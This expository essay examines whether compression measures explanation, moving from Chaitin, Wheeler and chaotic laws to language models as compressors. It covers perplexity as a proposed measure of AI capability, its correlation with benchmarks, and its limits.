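Chaitin defines what a good theory is, but Wheeler goes further and claims that a law of nature is an algorithm in the best possible compression of all the data about the universe. He offers this as an alternative to the philosopher David Lewis's account, in which laws are the axioms of the system that best balances simplicity against information.

Wheeler compares the inexact laws that scientists use to lossy compression, which saves more space than lossless compression by discarding detail, so the original file cannot be restored exactly. The usual formula for the period of a pendulum, T = 2π√(l/g), is lossy because it ignores friction and the width of the swing. Scientists accept as much loss as their purpose allows and add corrections when they need them. Wheeler believes that the true laws of nature are lossless, unless quantum events are fundamentally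 random, in which case the basic laws would be probabilistic.

A lossy law does not explain anything by Chaitin's definition, because some of its output is wrong. If someone appends a list of the errors, the same, unchanged law becomes the first part of a lossless description. Whether a law is lossy or lossless can therefore depend on whether anyone records its errors.

Wheeler's theory assumes that the universe is compressible. Zenil (2019), in *Compression is Comprehension*, written for a volume in Chaitin's honour, argues that it is. The planets seemed to wander until Kepler and Newton found the rules of their motion, and general relativity later accounted for motions that Newton's theory could not. Zenil says that what looks like noise becomes signal once science has mastered it. He also sees a trend toward fewer, more compact theories that explain more, and takes it as strong evidence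 that the world is algorithmically simple.

McAllister also holds that noise is unexplained signal, but draws nearly the opposite conclusion. He cites an astronomer who used old recordings of starlight to track atmospheric ozone through the twentieth century. Earlier observers had dismissed the traces of ozone in those recordings as noise. McAllister infers from such cases that every pattern in a data set is evidence of some structure in the world, so there may be as many structures as patterns. The history of science fits both readings. Zenil's inference also has a gap, because short laws make for simple data only if the conditions they apply to are simple too.

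### A short law with a long starting value

The physicists Chibbaro and Vulpiani (2017), in *Compressibility, Laws of Nature, Initial Conditions and Complexity*, show how much a short law can leave to the starting conditions. They take a number x between 0 and 1, double it and drop the whole-number part, and then repeat. Mathematicians write the rule as x → 2x mod 1. In binary, doubling moves the point one place to the right, so each step simply deletes the first digit:

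0.11010… → 0.1010… → 0.010…

The rule is chaotic, because any error in the starting value doubles at every step. Someone who knows the starting value to 20 binary digits knows nothing about where the value is after 20 steps. The rule takes only a few symbols to state, but longer predictions need more digits of the starting value.

How much the law compresses the data depends on what the instrument records. If it records the first 10 binary digits of x at each of 1,000 steps, the data total 10,000 bits. Successive entries share nine digits, so the law and about 1,010 digits of the starting value reproduce everything. A cruder instrument might record only whether x lies in the lower or upper half of the interval, which takes one bit per step. Those 1,000 bits are the first 1,000 digits of the starting value. For almost every starting value these digits are incompressible, so the law saves nothing.

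The law is exactly true in both cases, yet by Chaitin's criterion it explains the first record and not the second. He could answer that the cruder record gives no reason to believe in the law, since tosses of a fair coin would produce records of the same kind. That is correct if the cruder record is all one has, but someone who has learned the law from the better instrument can explain why the cruder record is irregular, even though she cannot compress that record.

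Wheeler has a defence against chaos in general. He points to Rule 30, a cellular automaton of Stephen Wolfram's in which a short rule updates a row of cells that are either on or off. From a single cell that is on, the rule produces an intricate and partly disordered pattern. An observer who saw only a small patch might be unable to compress it, even though the whole pattern follows from the rule. But the defence relies on the simple start. If the universe began in a state as irregular as a typical starting value of x, its complete history would contain all that irregularity.

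Chibbaro and Vulpiani conclude that finding a law involves more than compressing data. One also has to separate the law from the starting conditions, a step the physicist Eugene Wigner considered Newton's most important contribution to science, and find the right variables. A fluid is a vast number of molecules, but an engineer describes it by a few quantities such as velocity and temperature. Data alone are a poor guide to such choices. A forecaster who knows no laws can make a prediction by finding a past state that resembles the present one and seeing what followed. If the system has six effective dimensions and the states must match to one part in a hundred, finding a close match takes a record of about 100⁶, or a trillion, observations.

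Turbulence shows that physicists can trust a law without compressing a full record. The Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow fit on one line, but nobody can measure the starting state of a strongly turbulent flow well enough to reproduce its later course. Physicists accept the equations because they correctly predict the flow's short-term behavior, averages and statistical features.

This counts more against compression as a method of discovery than against compression as a measure. Once someone has found good variables, they usually shorten the description. The measure also works better when it allows for inputs. Chibbaro and Vulpiani consider an experimenter who shines light into glass at randomly chosen angles. No program can shorten the list of angles, but Snell's law of refraction gives the angle inside the glass for each one. The law compresses the relation between two sets of data,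 one of which may be entirely random.

### What a coin-toss model explains

Coin tosses are the clearest case of the problem, because the model doesn't compress the data at all and still seems right. Cosma Shalizi uses them against Chaitin in *The Computational Beauty of Nature*, a note in The Bactra Review on a book by Gary Flake. Shalizi argues that Chaitin admits too few kinds of description. Sequences of independent random events have the highest program-size complexity, yet a few words describe them well if we want only their statistics and not their exact order. Shalizi thinks little is lost this way, since science has to rely on statistics anyway.

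A biased coin's statistics shorten the record of its tosses. If 10,000 tosses give four times as many 0s as 1s, stating the number of 1s and then which sequence with that many 1s occurred takes about 7,200 bits. For a fair coin, the same procedure takes about 10,000 bits, so the model appears to be worthless.

*Kolmogorov's Last Discovery?* (Semenov, Shen and Vereshchagin, 2023) explains that the fair-coin model is useful because it is very simple and the two-part description based on it is almost always close to the shortest possible. When it is close, the model has left no further regularity to find. Chaitin's theorem explains why nobody can prove this for a given long sequence.

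Their explanation draws on a proposal that Kolmogorov made in the 1970s. The model is a finite set A of strings that contains the data x. The description consists of the shortest program for A, followed by the position of x in a list of A's members, which takes log₂|A| bits. If A contains only x, the total length is as short as possible, but the model includes every accident in the data. Kolmogorov therefore looked for the simplest model among those whose total is close to the shortest possible. For fair coin tosses, that model is the set of all strings of the given length. The data are as complex as they can be, but the program for the model is very short because there is almost no structure to describe.

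This separates structure from accident more clearly than Chaitin's single program does, but it does not capture everything scientists mean by a pattern. In *Real patterns and indispensability*, Suñé and Martínez object that a two-part code always reconstructs the whole data set, while scientists usually study parts of its structure. For example, geneticists study stretches of DNA in which one particular pair of bases is unusually common, and knowing where these stretches are is not enough to reconstruct a genome.

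For coin tosses, Chaitin's claim that incompressible data have no explanation therefore applies only to their exact order. If a fair coin lands heads 508 times in 1,000 tosses, no shorter program can produce the exact sequence, so the sequence has no explanation in his sense. But the number of heads does have an explanation, because more than 99% of all possible sequences of 1,000 tosses contain between 450 and 550 heads, and the model therefore leads us to expect a result in that range.

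A law might even require that there be no pattern. An ordinary probabilistic law allows every sequence, including one in which a fair coin lands heads forever. Barrett and Chen (2023), in *Algorithmic Randomness and Probabilistic Laws*, propose laws that permit only infinite sequences that are algorithmically random and have the right proportion of heads. Under such a law, the sequence of tosses would have to be incompressible. The requirement applies only to the infinite sequence, though, so it would allow any finite run, even a thousand heads in a row.

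## Compression as a measure of machine intelligence

Chaitin's definition of a theory excludes laws that give only probabilities. However, a code can use such a law's predictions to store the data in a file from which a computer can recover it exactly, and better predictions make the file shorter. Language models, the systems behind AI chatbots, can be used in the same way because they assign a probability to every possible next piece of a text. Some AI researchers therefore use compression to measure how intelligent these models are.

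### Turning predictions into a short file

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or parts of words. An outcome of probability p takes −log₂ p bits to encode, so a token takes 1 bit if its probability is one half and 3 bits if it is one eighth. A method called arithmetic coding encodes a whole message to within about 2 bits of the total for its tokens. *Understanding LLM Behaviors via Compression* (2025) describes it as repeatedly narrowing an interval. The coder divides the interval from 0 to 1 into one part for each possible token, as wide as that token's probability. It keeps the part for the actual token and repeats the process within that part for each later token.

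If three tokens in a row have probabilities 1/2, 1/8 and 1/4, the last interval is 1/64 wide. Six bits, or slightly more, are enough to name a number inside it, and the three separate costs of 1, 3 and 2 bits also add up to 6. The receiver runs the same model, divides the interval in the same way and reads off the tokens. For n tokens, *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) gives the approximate length of the file as

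−log₂ p(x₁) − log₂ p(x₂ | x₁) − … − log₂ p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁).

A compressor can also be converted into a predictor. If it needs L bits to encode a certain continuation of a text, that continuation gets a probability proportional to 2⁻ᴸ. Even gzip, an ordinary program for shrinking files, can generate text this way, though not well.

Developers train a language model by adjusting its parameters to give higher probabilities to the tokens that come next in a huge body of text. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, uses the sentence "I really like chocolate" to explain how to measure the model's success. The calculation takes the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to "chocolate" after the first three words, does the same for every other token, and averages the results. This average is the log loss, also called cross-entropy or log-perplexity,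 and its unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits. Lowering the loss on a text therefore shortens the file that arithmetic coding would produce from it. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so a perplexity of 2 means 1 bit per token, the same as for a fair coin toss.

Loss per token also depends on how a model splits text. Suppose one model splits a page into 1,000 tokens at 1.2 bits each, and another splits it into 800 tokens at 1.4 bits each. The second has the higher loss per token but produces the shorter file, 1,120 bits against 1,200. Researchers comparing models therefore often use bits per character.

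### Whether the model's own size counts

Chaitin's measure includes everything the computer needs to produce the data, and so does the scoring in the Hutter Prize, a competition that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter founded in 2006. Hutter's theory of intelligence builds on Solomonoff's work on prediction. Contestants compress a fixed extract from Wikipedia, now a billion bytes long, and the judges add the size of the decompressor to the size of the compressed file. The rules also limit running time and memory. By September 2024 the record was about 111 million bytes, roughly a ninth of the original.

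*Language Modeling Is Compression* (2023) tested much larger models with and without this rule. Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model that Google DeepMind had trained mainly on text, compressed small pieces of photographs to 43.4 per cent of their original size and recordings of speech to 16.4 per cent. PNG, which is designed for images, compressed the photographs to 58.5 per cent, and FLAC, which is designed for sound, compressed the speech to 30.3 per cent. These figures exclude Chinchilla's weights. At two bytes per parameter, the weights take up 140 billion bytes, so for a file of a billion bytes, the compressed file and the weights together would be at least 140 times the size of the original.

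Leaving out the weights amounts to choosing a programming language with Chinchilla built in. The invariance theorem allows this, but an interpreter that translates such a language into an ordinary one would have to contain the weights. At 1.1 trillion bits, it would be far larger than the file, which is 8 billion bits. *Agentic System as Compressor* (2026) accepts that message length is relative to the receiver. In its framework, a short message means only that the data are easy for a receiver who already has the model, not that they contain little information.

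The weights are small relative to the text used to train them. Chinchilla was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, so its 1.1 trillion bits of weights come to about 0.8 bits per token. A theory of the whole training text could include the weights and still be much shorter than the text, but a single file of a billion bytes is too small to justify such a large theory.

In *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models* (2018), Léonard Blier and Yann Ollivier avoid sending the weights. Sender and receiver start with the same untrained network. The sender encodes the first batch of data using the network's poor predictions, both sides train their copies on that batch, and the sender encodes the next batch using the improved network. By the end, the receiver has the trained weights too. The message contains only the training procedure and the coded data, and the length of the coded data is the sum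 of the losses during training.

In the experiments on labelled images, listing the labels for 60,000 handwritten digits takes 199,000 bits, because each label is one of ten possibilities. Encoding the labels while the network trained took about 4,000 bits, whereas listing the network's weights directly would have taken millions.

If the encoding and decoding computers carry out the arithmetic identically, the training procedure and the coded data form a program in Chaitin's sense. This is a good reply to the charge that large networks are too bulky to be theories, because the program does not include the network's weights. Its length includes the high losses from early in training, so the finished model's loss understates that length.

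### From file size to test scores

In 2024 researchers tested whether better compression goes with more intelligence. They compared about thirty public language models on twelve benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) covering knowledge, coding and mathematics. In each area, the correlation between the average score and the number of bits a model needed to encode each character of text was about −0.95, so models that compressed text better almost always scored higher. The result is more impressive because the models differed in size, training data and way of splitting text, and were not just versions of one model.

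*Is Compression Really Linear with Code Intelligence?* (2025) repeated the comparison with a wider range of programming languages and tasks, and with code that the models had not been trained on. It found a logarithmic curve rather than a straight line, and suggested that the earlier studies had covered only one end of the curve. On such a curve, bits cannot be converted into units of intelligence at a fixed rate, because saving a tenth of a bit corresponds to a different change in intelligence at different points.

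### Pachocki's proposal

In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argues that most of the techniques in modern AI only harness the intelligence that comes from "training a compressor" on a very large body of data. He recommends perplexity as a measure that AI companies can compare and use in shared safety standards. Jared Kaplan, chief science officer of Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main competitors, summarizes the proposal in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Each company would adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and would promise not to cross a limit until it had become better at understanding and monitoring its models.

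A Chinese account of the exchange, 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), lists Pachocki's reasons. Perplexity summarises broad ability in one number, doesn't reach a ceiling as quickly as benchmarks do, and may give early warning of abilities nobody has tested yet. Developers can also measure it after *pretraining*, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, and before the riskier stage of reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for completing tasks.

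Pachocki published the loss of OpenAI's models on a sample of the company's own code that it had held out of their training. The loss fell from 0.904 for GPT-4o, released in 2024, to 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026, and to 0.732 for an unreleased model. If the figures are nats per token, as in Raschka's explanation, the average number of bits needed to encode a token fell from about 1.30 to 1.10 and then 1.06. The geometric mean of the probability given to the correct token would then be about 40 per cent for GPT-4o and 47 per cent for Astra.

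Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that lower loss has accompanied advances in reasoning, mathematics and cybersecurity. But it is hard to predict which abilities a model will have at a given loss. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky remarked that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which point on Pachocki's scale. The scale can therefore be used to rank models, but it does not explain why a particular ability appears.

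METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, analysed the 13 models in the data. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the losses, leaving out OpenAI's unreleased model. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. The steeper line covers less than a year, and 机器之心 gives METR's range for the acceleration as 4 to 10 times. METR also found that scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, had not accelerated as much. The relationship between loss and ability is therefore unstable, though the index has no natural unit either.

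Some also doubt the measurement. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (thezvi, 2026) reports a concern that the figures may not correct for a change, from GPT-4 to GPT-4o, in how OpenAI's models split text. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve is an artifact. Although thezvi doubts this, the post mentions that OpenAI acknowledges having little held-out data.

### Models with the same loss and different abilities

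Kaplan's main objection is that loss does not measure what reinforcement learning adds. OpenAI's o1 and o3 are reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. The table lists OpenAI's published losses beside scores on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch index, as 机器之心 reports them.

| Model | Loss on OpenAI's code | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
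| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 compresses the code better than o3 but scores 12 points lower. Three successive versions of Claude Sonnet all had the same loss, 0.279 on Anthropic's own scale, but their scores rose from 130 to 132.9 and then 140.5.

In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Vladimir Ivanov studied 19 reasoning models whose weights anyone can download, all released between January 2025 and July 2026. Ivanov predicted each model's score on the Epoch index from its base model's loss and its own release date. At a fixed loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, about 52 per cent (uncertainty range 35 to 75 per cent) of the rate at which the best open models were improving. All the test text was newer than the models' training data, and the result was nearly the same for web pages as for code. Ivanov is unsure whether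 it applies to the leading closed models.

Part of the explanation is that loss is an average over all tokens. Suppose one token in a thousand depends on following a difficult argument, and a better model raises the probability of that token from 1/1,000 to 1/2. This saves 6.2 nats on that token but only about 0.006 nats per token over the whole text. A model could gain as much by predicting punctuation slightly better. The regularities that matter most to a reader may therefore have very little effect on compression.

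Ivanov gives the extreme case of a model that can do anything except produce the letter Z. It assigns Z a probability of zero, so its perplexity on any text with a Z is infinite. Program size is the better guide here, because a few extra lines of code could reserve a small probability for Z and would hardly lengthen the shortest program that uses the model to reproduce the text.

The reasoning models also differ from their base models in how much computing they do. A base model does roughly the same amount for every token. On digits of pi well beyond those it has memorised, it can do little better than guess, with a loss of 3.3 bits per digit. A reasoning model that recognises the number could write a short program to calculate the digits. Chaitin's measure would count that program, but the base model's loss doesn't reflect that anyone could find it.

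### Fixed data and unseen text

Chaitin's measure applies to a fixed set of data, which someone may examine for years before writing the program. Pachocki's measure uses text that was absent from training, so a model gains nothing by memorising its training text. Pachocki's measure therefore meets von Neumann's demand for prediction, which program size alone does not meet.

But a model's success on new text depends on the kind of text. A low loss on OpenAI's code means the model has learned the habits of programmers, including arbitrary ones such as how they name variables. Chaitin's definition has a similar weakness, since any regularity that shortens the program counts as explanation. In both cases, one has to choose data whose regularities are worth understanding.

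### Structure that a limited computer can find

Chaitin deliberately ignores running time, but a language model has to predict with the computing power available. The two approaches differ most on pseudorandom numbers. A cryptographic generator can expand a secret 256-bit key into a billion bits that look like coin tosses. The program-size complexity of the output is tiny, because a short program can contain the generator and the key. Yet if the generator is secure, no practical predictor without the key can noticeably compress the output.

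Marc Finzi and colleagues propose a measure for this situation in *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (January 2026). They use a two-part code and choose, among the models that run within a fixed time, the one that gives the shortest expected total length. They call the length of the chosen model the *epiplexity* of the data, and the rest of the total the time-bounded entropy. For the pseudorandom bits, nearly all of the total is time-bounded entropy, and the epiplexity is close to zero. To estimate epiplexity with a neural network, they use Blier and Ollivier's idea of coding the data during training, and add up how many more bits the data take this way than they would with the finished network.

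The time limit in epiplexity gives a better account of chess than program size, under which the complete table of best moves is almost trivial. A learner with limited time cannot search every line, so it has to learn about openings, threats and pawn structures instead. That knowledge makes the model longer, and epiplexity counts it as structure in the data. The model may even be longer than the program that generated the data, which is impossible under Chaitin's measure because the generating program is itself a complete description.

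Epiplexity is closer to what a student of chess means by understanding, but it depends on the computing time allowed, so the same data can have little structure for one computer and a lot for another. Chaitin wanted a measure that depends only on the data.

### Compressed concepts and written programs

A language model's weights are billions of numbers, and nobody can read a theory of grammar or physics from them. Queloz and Beckmann respond to the objection that a zip program compresses text without understanding it. They argue that even such a program is sensitive to some structure, though this structure is in the representation, such as repeated strings of letters, rather than in what the text is about. They conclude that compression alone does not settle what someone or something understands. We cannot tell from a language model's low loss which structures produced it.

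In *From Tokens to Thoughts* (2025), Chen Shani and colleagues compared the concepts of language models with those of people. They used data from classic psychology experiments in which people had sorted 1,049 items into 34 categories, such as birds or furniture, and had judged how typical each item was of its category. They then clustered the models' internal representations of the same words. The clusters matched the human categories better than chance, but the models captured much less of people's judgements of typicality, such as that a robin is a more typical bird than a penguin.

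The study also scored each set of categories by adding the information needed to specify an item's category to the detail lost by grouping it with other items. The models scored better than people. If better compression always meant better understanding, this result would imply that the models understand birds and furniture better than people do. Shani and colleagues suggest that human categories keep detail that is useful in varied situations, which makes them less efficient. The score is a statistic about clusters, not the length of a program, so the result does not refute Chaitin's thesis, but it is evidence against treating every gain in compression as a gain in comprehension.

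Ori Yoran and colleagues tested something closer to Chaitin's definition in *The KoLMogorov Test* (2025) by asking language models for the shortest program that outputs a given sequence of data. Some sequences came from recordings, text and DNA, and others from programs the researchers had generated. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, both from 2024, did poorly on both kinds. Smaller models trained on the generated sequences compressed new sequences of that kind better than earlier methods did, but the improvement carried over poorly to the real data.

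AI models have become far better programmers since then, so the low scores are out of date. The test is still useful because the model must write an explicit program, which a person can run, measure and try to read. GPT-4o predicts the next token well enough to compress text better than gzip, but in most cases it could not write a short rule for the data it was given.
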